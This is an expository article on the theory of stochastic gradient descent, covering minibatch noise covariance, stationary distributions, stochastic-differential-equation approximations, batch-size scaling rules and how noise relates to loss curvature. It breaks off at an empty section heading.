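# Stationary distributions of stochastic gradient descent and the stochastic-differential-equation view of implicit bias

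## Stochastic gradient descent, its noise and what implicit bias means

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in one variant or another, trains most neural networks. It adjusts a network's weights in small steps, computing each from a small random sample of the training data. Because the steps have a finite size and the samples differ, the weights usually keep moving after the training loss levels off. Two bodies of theory start from this fact and try to explain which of many possible networks training produces. One studies the probability distribution that the weights settle into. The other replaces the loss with a slightly corrected one, because continuous gradient descent on the corrected loss follows the discrete steps more closely than it would on the original.

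### The update

A neural network is a function with a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights; the vector θ collects them all. For each training example i, a loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how far the network's output lies from the target. The training loss L(θ) is the average of ℓᵢ(θ) over all N examples, and its gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which L rises fastest. Plain gradient descent steps against this gradient. With millions of examples every such step is expensive, so SGD draws a minibatch of B examples, averages the gradients of those alone, and steps against that average:

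gₜ = (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), summed over the examples i in the minibatch

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

The learning rate η sets the length of the step, and B is the batch size.

Practitioners usually add momentum and weight decay. Momentum gives the weights a velocity v. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analyse the "heavy-ball" form, vₜ = βvₜ₋₁ − ηgₜ followed by θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ, with β between 0 and 1. Each gradient also contributes to later steps, scaled by β, β² and so on, so in total it moves the weights by η/(1 − β) times its size, or 10η times its size at the common setting β = 0.9. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. For plain SGD it amounts to adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, as Yaida (2018) did with λ = 0.01 in *Fluctuation-Dissipation Relations for Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

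The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, and its eigenvalues measure how strongly the loss curves in different directions. Moving a distance s from a minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ½hs². A minimum is sharp if H has large eigenvalues there, and flat if they are all small. Curvature also limits the learning rate η. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement along that eigenvector by 1 − ηh, so gradient descent diverges if h exceeds 2/η.

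### The noise in a minibatch gradient

The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but any single one misses it by a random amount. The noise covariance C is the covariance matrix of that error. It records how large the error is in each direction of weight space and how errors in different directions go together. Let S be the same matrix for the gradient of one randomly drawn example. For B independent draws the covariances add, and the factor 1/B in the average enters squared:

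C = (1/B²) · (B · S) = S/B

A larger batch therefore shrinks the noise by the same factor in every direction. In *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026) stress that this result does not require Gaussian noise.

Some results need the second-moment matrix M instead, the average of the outer product of the minibatch gradient with itself. The two matrices differ by the outer product of the full gradient:

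M = C + ∇L ∇Lᵀ

At a minimum, ∇L is zero and the matrices are equal. Elsewhere, M stays above zero however large the batch. Papers use the letter C for different matrices. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) uses it for the single-example matrix S, while Yaida writes M as C with a tilde.

For example, suppose a model has one weight θ and two training examples with targets −1 and +1, whose losses are ½(θ + 1)² and ½(θ − 1)². Their gradients are θ + 1 and θ − 1, which average to θ. The training loss is ½θ² + ½, which has its minimum at θ = 0 and a Hessian of 1. With a batch size of one, the gradient noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability at every θ. The noise covariance C is therefore 1 everywhere, while the second moment M of the stochastic gradient is 1 + θ².

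### How the minibatches are drawn

The formula C = S/B assumes independent draws, as in sampling with replacement, where the algorithm picks B examples one at a time and may pick the same one twice.

If each batch instead contains B different examples, the draws are no longer independent. Boresta, De Santis and Lucidi (2025) derive the correction in *On the Batch Size Selection in Stochastic Gradient Methods Using No-Replacement Sampling*. A batch of all N examples has no error, so the covariance between any two draws must equal −1/(N − 1) times the variance of one draw. Substituting this covariance into the general formula multiplies the noise variance by (N − B)/(N − 1). For 50,000 examples and a batch of 100, the factor is 0.998, and most papers drop it. It matters for large batches because sampling with replacement leaves some noise even when B = N, as the batch repeats some examples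 and misses others.

Most training software instead shuffles the dataset, splits it into K = N/B batches, works through all of them (one epoch), and shuffles again. Each batch alone still has the covariance just given, but the batches in an epoch depend on one another. With the weights held fixed, the K minibatch gradients of an epoch average to exactly ∇L, so their errors sum to zero. Kühn and Rosenow show that the errors at any two steps of the same epoch have a correlation of −1/(K − 1). This prediction closely matched their measurements late in the training of a real network, over 20 epochs of 1,000 steps each. Each correlation is only −1/999 in that case, but each step has 999 of them, and together they cancel its noise completely.

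In online sampling, every batch consists of new examples from the data source, and no example is reused. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, give large language models as a common case, since their training often passes over the data only once. With this kind of sampling, L is the expected loss over the data source rather than an average over a fixed dataset, and C = S/B holds exactly.

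### Many minima with the same loss

Networks usually have far more weights than the data can determine. The smallest example is a two-layer network with one weight per layer and output w₁w₂x. With a single training example, x = 1 with target 1, the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is zero at every point of the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. Zero loss puts only one condition on the two weights, which leaves one free dimension. Each branch of the hyperbola is a manifold of minima, a connected set of weight settings that all reach the minimum loss.

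The same count works for large networks. Fitting N examples exactly imposes N equations on d weights, which should leave d − N free dimensions. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved this for networks with smooth activation functions and one output number per example. If an exact fit exists, the minima form a smooth surface of dimension d − N, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the targets. When the gradients of the N equations are linearly independent, the Hessian at each minimum has N positive eigenvalues and d − N zeros, one for each direction in which the weights can move without raising the loss. Cooper also showed that an exact fit exists for a suitable smooth activation if the last hidden layer is at least N units wide. The theorem does not establish that the surface is in one piece, but Huang and Deng review separate evidence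 on this question, including experiments that join independently trained networks by paths of near-zero loss.

Minima on the same manifold can differ in sharpness and still represent the same function. On the hyperbola, the non-zero Hessian eigenvalue is w₁² + w₂², which equals 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, ¼), although both points give the output x for every input x. Many researchers associate flat minima with good performance on new data. Huang and Deng point out that this kind of rescaling also works in networks of rectified linear units (units that pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise), and that it makes naive measures of sharpness unreliable.

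Minima can also differ in the function they compute. Suppose a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on one example, the input (1, 1) with target 1. Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits this example perfectly. On the new input (1, 0), however, the solution (½, ½) predicts ½ and the solution (1½, −½) predicts 1½. Both have zero training loss, so the loss alone gives no reason to expect training to find one rather than the other.

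The training procedure determines which solution is reached. In this example every gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so training changes both weights by the same amount. A run from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), and a run from (1, −1) ends at (1½, −½). Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, recounts the general result that training a linear regression model leads to the solution closest to the starting point. This result holds for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, and extends to SGD.

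Implicit bias is any tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with equal training loss, caused by the training procedure and by how the function depends on the weights. Weight decay does not count, because it explicitly changes the loss. Vardi considers implicit bias important because most solutions that fit an overparameterized network's training data do badly on new data, yet gradient methods tend to find ones that do well. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) adds that changing the algorithm, or only its settings, can change the bias. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) acknowledge in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* that implicit bias in nonlinear networks is still not fully understood. Some AI safety researchers care about the question because, as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You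 Eat*, two networks with equal training performance can work differently inside and behave differently in new situations, so testing alone cannot establish that a system is safe.

The linear example produced a bias without noise or a finite step. Researchers disagree about how much these two add in real networks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which noise leads to sparser solutions, with more weights at zero, and other work in which noise makes no difference to the result.

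### Stationary distributions

With a constant learning rate and independently drawn batches, θ follows a Markov chain, because its next value depends only on its current value and on fresh randomness. With momentum, the chain's state must also include the velocity, and with reshuffling it must include the examples not yet used in the epoch, unless we track the chain only at the end of each epoch.

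A stationary distribution of SGD is a probability distribution over the weights that does not change after another SGD step. The weights in each run keep changing, but if the weights across many runs follow this distribution now, they will still follow it after the next step.

In the problem with targets −1 and +1, the update for a batch of one is θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₜ + ηx, where x is the target drawn. If η = ½ and θ is uniformly distributed on [−1, 1], then halving θ gives a uniform distribution on [−½, ½]. Adding −½ or +½ with equal probability shifts this to [−1, 0] or [0, 1], and the two together restore the original distribution. The uniform distribution on [−1, 1] is therefore stationary, and SGD never settles at the minimum, which is at zero.

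Reducing the step size tenfold, from η = 0.1 to η = 0.01, narrows the stationary distribution roughly threefold, from a standard deviation of about 0.23 to about 0.07. The spread also depends on how the examples are sampled. If SGD reshuffles the two examples each epoch, then at η = 0.1 the standard deviation is about 0.10 after the first step of an epoch and only 0.017 after the second, because the second step's gradient error nearly cancels the first's.

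Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, studied strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. They proved that with a small enough constant step size η and independent noise, SGD has exactly one stationary distribution and approaches it exponentially fast from any starting point. The typical distance from the minimum scales with √η. The mean of the stationary distribution is the minimum when the loss is quadratic, but on other losses it can be off by an amount proportional to η.

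Neural network losses are not strongly convex, and SGD on them can have more than one stationary distribution. Yaida gives the example of full-batch training, where any distribution concentrated at a single minimum is stationary, and expects several separate stationary distributions at small learning rates too. The one a run reaches then depends on its history.

### Two strategies

The first strategy is to treat the weights as a randomly moving particle and find its long-run distribution, which describes where the particle spends its time once its starting point no longer matters. The motion is usually modelled with a stochastic differential equation, a continuous-time equation with a deterministic drift and a random term. Training favours solutions in regions where the long-run distribution has high probability.

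The alternative is to correct the loss for the finite step. Gradient descent with step η follows the gradient flow of a modified loss more closely than that of L. For full-batch training, the modified loss is L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² to first order in η, and for minibatches the correction involves the minibatch gradients. Training therefore favours solutions and paths with small gradients. This approach describes a run from its actual starting point and applies even if training has not become stationary, but it becomes less accurate as η grows because it drops higher powers of η.

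## From discrete steps to a stochastic differential equation

The long-run distribution of SGD is hard to calculate from the discrete update, because the noise changes with the weights and each step builds on the last. Most work therefore approximates SGD with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), for which well-developed tools exist. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training, and researchers disagree about whether it is valid for long-run behaviour at all.

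### Building the equation

Number the steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and split each minibatch gradient into the full gradient and a random error εₖ with mean zero and covariance C. The update becomes

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) − ηεₖ

If each step takes time η, then k steps take time t = kη. Without the error term, the updates give a crude numerical solution of the gradient flow dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

Brownian motion W(t) is the continuous counterpart of the error term. Its change over an interval of length Δt is Gaussian with mean zero and variance Δt, and changes over separate intervals are independent. Because these changes partly cancel, the typical distance from the start grows like √t.

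Over one step the SGD noise ηεₖ has covariance η²C. Over the same time η, each component of W changes by an amount with variance η. Multiplying that change by (ηC)^½, the matrix whose square is ηC, gives a random displacement with covariance ηC · η = η²C, as required. The SDE is therefore

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + (ηC(θ))^½ dW

The first term is the drift and the second is the diffusion. One of the two factors of η in the noise covariance becomes the time step, and the other remains in the equation as a constant.

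SGD noise is not exactly Gaussian. The usual justification for treating it as Gaussian is the central limit theorem. A minibatch gradient averages B independent terms, so its error is close to Gaussian when B is large. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026), for example, gives this argument and then analyses only the SDE. The argument fails for a batch of one, but the sum of many small steps can still be close to Gaussian.

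An SDE describes single random paths. The Fokker–Planck equation describes the density p(θ, t) of a large number of them, much as one might describe a cloud of smoke without following each particle:

∂p/∂t = Σᵢ ∂ᵢ(p ∂ᵢL) + (η/2) Σᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ(Cᵢⱼ p)

Here ∂ᵢ is the derivative with respect to the i-th weight. The first sum moves probability toward lower loss, and the second spreads it out. A density that makes the right-hand side zero is a stationary distribution of the SDE.

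For the problem with targets −1 and +1, the SDE is dθ = −θ dt + √η dW. Starting from θ₀, θ at time t is Gaussian with mean θ₀e⁻ᵗ and variance (η/2)(1 − e⁻²ᵗ). Movement towards the minimum dominates at first, and fluctuations dominate later. With θ₀ = 1 and η = 0.01, the mean falls to one standard deviation after about 265 steps. Li, Tai and E (2015), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, solved an equivalent problem with the loss doubled and the learning rate halved, using a slightly more accurate SDE. The mean and standard deviation of 5,000 simulated SGD runs agreed well with their solution.

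The stationary variance is η/2 for the SDE and η/(2 − η) for SGD. At η = 0.01 the two differ by half a percent, but at η = ½ the SDE gives 0.25 and SGD gives ⅓. At η = ½, SGD's stationary distribution is uniform on [−1, 1], while the SDE's is a Gaussian with about 5% of its probability outside that interval.

### What the theorems prove

Brownian motion and minibatch sampling are separate sources of randomness, so it makes no sense to compare an SDE path with an SGD run step by step. The theorems compare averages over many runs. Take any smooth quantity g(θ) that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as the squared length of the weight vector, and write ⟨g⟩ for its average. The SDE is a weak approximation of order α if for every such g and every time T there is a constant c, independent of η, such that

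|⟨g(θₖ)⟩ − ⟨g(θ(kη))⟩| ≤ c η^α for every step k up to T/η

The left-hand average is over SGD runs and the right-hand one over solutions of the SDE.

Li, Tai and E gave the first rigorous proof, for a finite dataset, in the 2017 version of their paper. Their 2018 paper, *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, weakened the smoothness conditions and extended the result to online sampling and momentum. The SDE above approximates SGD to order 1, and a small change to its drift raises the order to 2. The most restrictive condition is that each example's gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance the weights move. The result does not require a convex loss or Gaussian noise.

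The proof first compares one SGD step with the SDE run for a time η. The step changes the weights by −η∇L on average, and the average outer product of the change with itself is η²M. The SDE reproduces both up to errors of order η². The shape of the noise first matters in the third moments, which are only of order η³. The proof then replaces the SGD steps with stretches of the SDE, one at a time. Each replacement adds an error of order η², and a time T contains T/η steps, so the total error is of order η.

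This guarantee is weaker than it seems. Perko (2025), in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, points out that gradient flow, which has no noise, is also an order-1 approximation of SGD, and so is an SDE with almost any other diffusion matrix. This is because noise changes averages by an amount of order η, the size of error that the theorem allows. To compare the SDEs with gradient flow, Perko calculated the leading error exactly for linear regression on fresh data. The SDEs were usually closer to SGD, because the data contained noise that no model could fit, but the ranking depended on the batch size and on how heavy-tailed the input features were.

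The theorems also require independent batches, so they do not cover reshuffling. Perko proposes a substitute whose driving path repeats its increments each epoch, possibly in a different order, but leaves a rigorous approximation theorem to future work.

### Why this does not cover the stationary state

The constant c depends on T. For any fixed training time, the error vanishes as η shrinks, but a stationary distribution describes the limit of infinite time at fixed η. In that limit c can grow without bound, so the theorem no longer guarantees a small error.

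Feng, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation*, explain why a better proof cannot remove this limit in general. Suppose the loss has two separate minima. If every minibatch loss curves upwards near a minimum and the noise is bounded, SGD with a small enough learning rate stays near it forever. The SDE can eventually cross to the other minimum, because Brownian motion can produce arbitrarily large displacements. SGD then has a separate stationary distribution at each minimum, while the SDE moves between them.

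Li and Wang (2022), in *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent*, proved an error bound of order η² that holds for all times if the average loss is strongly convex. Their SDE has the altered drift, and they switch off its noise far from the minimum. For general losses, their bound holds only up to a time of order log(1/η), which merely doubles when η falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. Theory therefore supports using the SDE to describe fluctuations around one minimum, but not to predict which minima SGD favors in the long run.

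### Whether SGD is an SDE at all

Yaida calls the derivation of the SDE inconsistent because it sends the time step η to zero while keeping the η in (ηC)^½ fixed. The random kick in an SDE during a short time dt is proportional to √dt, whereas the kick in SGD with dt = η is proportional to dt, which is much smaller. A unit of time contains 1/η steps, each adding a variance of η²C, so the total variance is ηC. As η goes to zero, this vanishes and leaves gradient flow without noise. Shrinking the batch size B along with η would preserve the noise, since C = S/B, but a batch must contain at least one example.

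This objection does not apply to the theorems above because they do not take such a limit. For each learning rate η, they compare SGD with a separate SDE, whose noise also fades as η falls, and bound the difference. They do not establish whether the difference is small at the learning rates people use.

Testing this directly would mean simulating the SDE for a real network, which requires the full gradient and the noise covariance at very short intervals. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a cheaper method, stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG). At each step it draws two independent minibatches with gradients g and g′, and uses the learning rate η/l with the combined gradient

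½(1 + √(2l − 1)) g + ½(1 − √(2l − 1)) g′

The two coefficients sum to 1, so the average gradient is still ∇L. Their squares sum to l, so the noise covariance rises to lC. The diffusion covariance is (η/l) · lC = ηC, so every value of l gives the same SDE. Setting l = 1 gives ordinary SGD. As l grows at fixed η, the method converges to the SDE, with an error of order 1/l over any fixed time.

Li, Malladi and Arora trained a 32-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8. For values of l up to 32, the validation accuracy closely followed that of SGD. Yaida is right that SGD has no limit in which it becomes the SDE, but in this setting the SDE still reproduced the trained network's performance.

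### The discrete Fokker–Planck equation

Yaida's second complaint is that the usual Fokker–Planck equation contains the wrong matrix, the noise covariance C instead of the second-moment matrix M. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, develop this point. They start from an exact statement: the probability of finding the weights at θ after a step is the sum, over all starting points and minibatches, of the probability of a step that ends at θ. Expanding this in powers of η gives a discrete Fokker–Planck equation,

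pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + η Σᵢ ∂ᵢ(pₖ ∂ᵢL) + (η²/2) Σᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ(Mᵢⱼ pₖ) + terms of order η³

where pₖ is the density after k steps. Since M = C + ∇L∇Lᵀ, the equation has an extra second-order term that the SDE's equation lacks. Yaida estimates that this term is negligible near stationarity if η times the curvature is much less than 1 in every direction, because the gradients there are then small compared with the noise.

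An example by Ignashin and colleagues shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose there is one weight, and both the slope and the curvature of the loss vary between minibatches. This is common: in linear regression, the curvature for a single example is its squared input. Let the minibatch gradient be hₖθ + aₖ, where the curvature hₖ has mean h and variance Γ, and the gradient noise aₖ has mean zero and variance σ². The update is

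θₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηhₖ)θₖ − ηaₖ

and the average V of θ² therefore follows

Vₖ₊₁ = [(1 − ηh)² + η²Γ] Vₖ + η²σ²

With discrete steps, V converges only if ηΓ < h(2 − ηh). In the SDE, the noise covariance is C = σ² + Γθ², and V follows dV/dt = −2hV + η(σ² + ΓV). V then converges whenever ηΓ < 2h, which is a looser condition.

With h = 1 and η = ½, SGD has a finite long-run variance only if the curvature variance Γ is below 3, while the SDE allows any Γ below 4. At Γ = 3.5, the SDE has a long-run variance of 2σ². For SGD, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.875 = 1.125, so the variance grows by 12.5% with each step and doubles about every six steps. Adding Gaussian noise with covariance C to full gradient descent in discrete steps gives the same recursion for V. The error therefore comes entirely from replacing steps with continuous time, and improving the Gaussian approximation would not help.

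The variance can grow without every run diverging. If the curvatures are Gaussian, a typical step in this example shrinks θ to about 0.57 times its size before adding fresh noise. The distribution of the weights still settles, but rare long excursions make its tails so heavy that its variance is infinite.

Replacing C with M in the SDE corrects both the threshold and the long-run variance, including the variance of ⅓ for the problem with targets −1 and +1 at η = ½. But with the full batch, gradient descent is deterministic and C is zero, while M is not, so the modified SDE contains random motion that the algorithm does not have. In the two-target problem, it also puts about 8% of its probability outside [−1, 1], more than the original SDE does, so its distribution is wrong even though its variance is correct.

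Ignashin and colleagues tested their account on a language model with 6.6 million weights. They started 50 runs from one point and measured the variance along the 20 sharpest directions at three learning rates. The SDE increasingly underestimated the variance as the learning rate rose, while the discrete prediction, with one constant fitted at the lowest rate, remained consistent with the data. Their analysis assumes sampling with replacement and a loss that is approximately quadratic near the starting point.

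### Changing the batch size with plain SGD

The best-known practical use of the SDE is a rule for changing the batch size. Since C = S/B, the diffusion covariance is (η/B)S, and the SDE depends on η and B only through their ratio. The linear scaling rule therefore multiplies the learning rate by the same factor κ as the batch size. An epoch then has κ times fewer steps, each κ times longer, so it covers the same length of time in the SDE.

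Practitioners found this rule by experiment before the SDE explained it. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, recount that an early analysis instead proposed multiplying the learning rate by √κ. This keeps the noise covariance of each step, η²S/B, constant. But a larger batch means fewer steps per epoch, so the total noise per epoch falls by a factor of κ.

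The linear scaling rule fails for large batches because M, unlike C, includes the full-gradient term ∇L∇Lᵀ. Since ηM = (η/B)S + η∇L∇Lᵀ, scaling η and B by the same factor κ leaves the first term unchanged but multiplies the second by κ. When κ is large enough, the second term is no longer negligible.

Li, Malladi and Arora turned this into a test for networks with normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the output of such a network, so every gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector. Each SGD step then lengthens the vector by Pythagoras' theorem, and weight decay with strength λ shortens it. In the stationary state, which they assume training reaches, the two effects balance:

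2λ⟨‖θ‖²⟩ ≈ η(G + N)

Here G is the average squared length of the full gradient, and N is the average total variance of the minibatch gradient, the trace of C. For the SDE, the right-hand side is only ηN, so the two long-run states can agree closely only if N is large compared with G.

Under the linear rule, N should fall to N/κ while G and the weight norm stay the same. But the balance then requires η(κG + N) to equal η(G + N), and the gap between the two sides widens as κ grows. If the long-run averages are allowed to differ by at most a factor of r, the rule must fail once κ exceeds r²(1 + N/G). With r = √2 and a baseline run where N = 10G, the batch can grow at most 22-fold.

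Li, Malladi and Arora measured G and N in single runs of three networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the predicted limits with the batch sizes at which test error rose sharply. Their condition guarantees only that the linear rule fails beyond the limit, but in practice the rule also worked almost up to it. For the 32-layer network, they predicted failure at a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, both eight times their earlier values. There the SVAG simulations converged to a different accuracy curve from SGD's, and SGD performed worse than the simulated SDE. The agreement at a batch size of 128 therefore does not show that the SDE approximates SGD at much larger batch sizes. Nor does the linear rule's success show that SGD resembles its SDE. They constructed an example where the rule holds at every batch size although SGD never resembles its SDE, because the noise stays far from Gaussian.

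### Adaptive optimizers

Adam, a standard choice for training language models, and RMSprop both divide each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Malladi and colleagues derived SDEs for both and obtained a different scaling rule from SGD's.

The argument is simplest for a single weight whose average gradient ḡ is the same everywhere, with minibatch noise of standard deviation σ. If σ is much larger than ḡ, the running average of squared gradients is about σ², and each step changes the weight by −(η/σ)g. After k steps, the average change is −kηḡ/σ and its variance is kη². Multiplying the batch size by κ divides σ by √κ and, for a fixed number of epochs, divides k by κ. The average change and variance then stay the same if the learning rate increases by a factor of √κ.

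The full square-root scaling rule also adjusts the decay rates β, which determine how quickly old gradients fade from the optimizer's running averages. It multiplies each 1 − β by κ so that the averages cover the same number of examples, and it divides ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero, by √κ. With Adam's common setting of β₁ = 0.9 for the average of the gradients, the new β₁ reaches zero at κ = 10, so a larger κ requires starting from a β₁ closer to 1.

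Malladi and colleagues proved that runs with the original and rescaled settings differ by an error of order (1 + κ)η² over a fixed number of epochs. The proof for Adam assumes that the runs agree after a short initial phase. In their image classification tests on CIFAR-10, raising the batch size from 256 to 8,192 changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. In larger tests, the gap was at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy for image models and 0.5 in perplexity for language models. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text.

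Like the linear rule, the square-root rule depends on noisy gradients. Malladi and colleagues show that no SDE can approximate RMSprop if the average gradient is much larger than the noise, so the derivation of the rule no longer applies when the batch is large enough.

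## The shape of minibatch noise

The SDE for SGD contains the loss and the noise covariance C, so every result about its long-run distribution requires some description of C. If the loss has curvature h along one direction and the noise has variance c there, the stationary variance of the weights in that direction is ηc/(2h), because noise spreads the weights and curvature pulls them back. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the weights' variance is 100 times smaller in a sharp direction with h = 100 than in a flat one with h = 1. If c is proportional to h, the two variances are equal. If c is proportional to h², the variance is 100 times larger in the sharp direction.

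### How C varies

In the problem with targets −1 and +1, C equals 1 at every θ, but C usually varies with θ. With squared error, the gradient for one example is the residual (the prediction minus the target) times the gradient of the prediction, so the noise usually grows as the weights move away from a good fit.

The size of C also varies greatly between directions. In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) computed the eigenvalues of C for small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The k-th largest eigenvalue fell roughly like k^−s, with s about 1.3 for LeNet. At that rate, the 100th eigenvalue is about 400 times smaller than the first. Untrained networks and networks trained on random labels showed the same pattern.

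C is also zero wherever the squared-error loss L is zero. Squared error is never negative, so every example's loss is then at its minimum and every example's gradient is zero, which leaves no minibatch noise. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, use this to argue against the common assumption that C is proportional to H, since H is rarely zero at such a point.

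### The Fisher argument

The classical argument for that assumption applies to models that output probabilities. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and the cross-entropy loss for an example is minus the logarithm of the probability of its label. The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the second derivatives of the sum are zero. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives from this that if we draw each label from the model's own probabilities, the average outer product of the loss gradient with itself equals the average Hessian of the loss. This matrix is the Fisher information matrix F.

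Getting from F to C takes two assumptions. Near a minimum the full gradient is negligible, so C is about 1/B times the average outer product of the gradients for the actual training labels. If the model's probabilities also match the true distribution of labels, the training labels behave like draws from the model. That average is then F, and F is the Hessian of the training loss:

C ≈ F/B ≈ H/B

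Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, compared the entries of C and H/B for a trained three-layer network on MNIST and found a correlation of up to 0.999. Xie later revised this picture with Tang and other colleagues, noting that the earlier tests had covered only the small eigenvalues. They computed thousands of the largest ones and found that some eigenvalues of C differed from those of H by more than a factor of ten, even near minima.

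The weak point is the assumption that the model matches the labels. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) note in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that a training set usually gives each input one fixed label. A perfect match then requires the model to give every training label a probability of 1. A standard classifier can do this only in the limit of infinitely large weights, where the gradients and the noise vanish.

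The error can be large in a model with two classes. Let q be the model's probability for the correct label. The loss has a squared gradient of (1 − q)² and a curvature of q(1 − q) with respect to the model's output score. If the label were drawn at random from the model, the average squared gradient would be q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q), which equals the curvature, as the Fisher identity requires. With the correct label fixed and q = 0.99, the squared gradient is 0.0001 and the curvature is 0.0099, about 100 times larger.

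### C and the second moment of curvature

Zhang and colleagues replace the Fisher argument with one that works for any loss, using a single fully connected layer that multiplies its input activity a by a weight matrix W. Suppose two examples i and j of the same class have activities a and a + Δa. Changing the activity by Δa affects the layer's output exactly as changing the weights by ΔW does, provided ΔW a = W Δa. The loss for j therefore equals the loss for i at the slightly different weights W + ΔW. To leading order, the gradients of the two examples differ by HᵢΔw, where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss for i and Δw is ΔW written as a vector.

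Minibatch noise consists of such differences between examples. If Δw has no preferred direction, averaging their outer products gives

C ∝ average of Hᵢ², while H = average of Hᵢ

In two-class logistic regression, the gradient's outer product for an input x is (1 − q)²xxᵀ and the Hessian is q(1 − q)xxᵀ, where q is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. When q is close to 1 and all inputs have the same length, the outer product is approximately proportional to the square of the Hessian.

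Let Hⱼⱼ be the curvature along the j-th eigenvector of H, and Cⱼⱼ the noise variance in that direction. If no example's loss curves downwards in any direction, and no example's curvature exceeds κ, then for some constant b

b Hⱼⱼ² ≤ Cⱼⱼ ≤ bκ Hⱼⱼ

The lower bound holds because an average of squares is at least the square of the average. If Cⱼⱼ is proportional to a power γ of Hⱼⱼ, the two bounds imply that γ lies between 1 and 2. The derivation assumes closely matched pairs and per-example gradients that are small relative to the curvature, so it suits the late phase of training.

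Zhang and colleagues tested this on fully connected and convolutional networks, using 3, 6 or 10 classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They trained with plain SGD until the networks correctly classified every training example with cross-entropy loss, or more than 95% of them with squared-error loss. In each network they analysed one matrix of about 2,500 weights and fitted γ over 200 to 1,500 of the sharpest directions. The ranges below cover all three class counts, with four runs for each.

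| Data and network | γ, squared error | γ, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.96–1.07 | 1.14–1.22 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.98–1.03 | 1.31–1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.00–1.12 | 1.27–1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.00–1.04 | 1.08–1.10 |

C is therefore close to proportional to H for squared error, even though the Fisher argument does not apply there, and grows faster than H for cross-entropy, where the argument was supposed to apply. The squared-error networks still converted their outputs to probabilities before computing the loss, so they are not ordinary regression models.

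Under both losses, a single large eigenvalue dominates each example's Hessian Hᵢ. Under cross-entropy, the larger this eigenvalue is, the better its eigenvector aligns with those of H, whereas under squared error its size is unrelated to the alignment. When Zhang and colleagues replaced all the dominant eigenvalues with their mean, the squared-error results hardly changed, while the cross-entropy exponent fell towards 1. They leave open why cross-entropy links eigenvalue size to alignment.

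To measure how well the eigenvectors of C and H agree, Zhang and colleagues wrote C in the eigenbasis of H and scaled its off-diagonal entries like correlations. Perfect agreement would make all of these entries zero. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, their average size over the top 100 directions was 0.066, against about 0.2 after a random rotation of C. A more standard measure, the size of CH − HC, sometimes showed worse agreement than the random baseline, which they attribute to the heavy weight it gives to the few sharpest directions.

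These results apply to individual layers. In a deeper network, γ fell from each layer to the next toward the output, so the layers together need not follow a single power law. The networks were also small. For larger generative models, *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a positive correlation between C and H in various layers, which is a weaker claim than a power law with a particular exponent.

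### Squared error with fresh label noise

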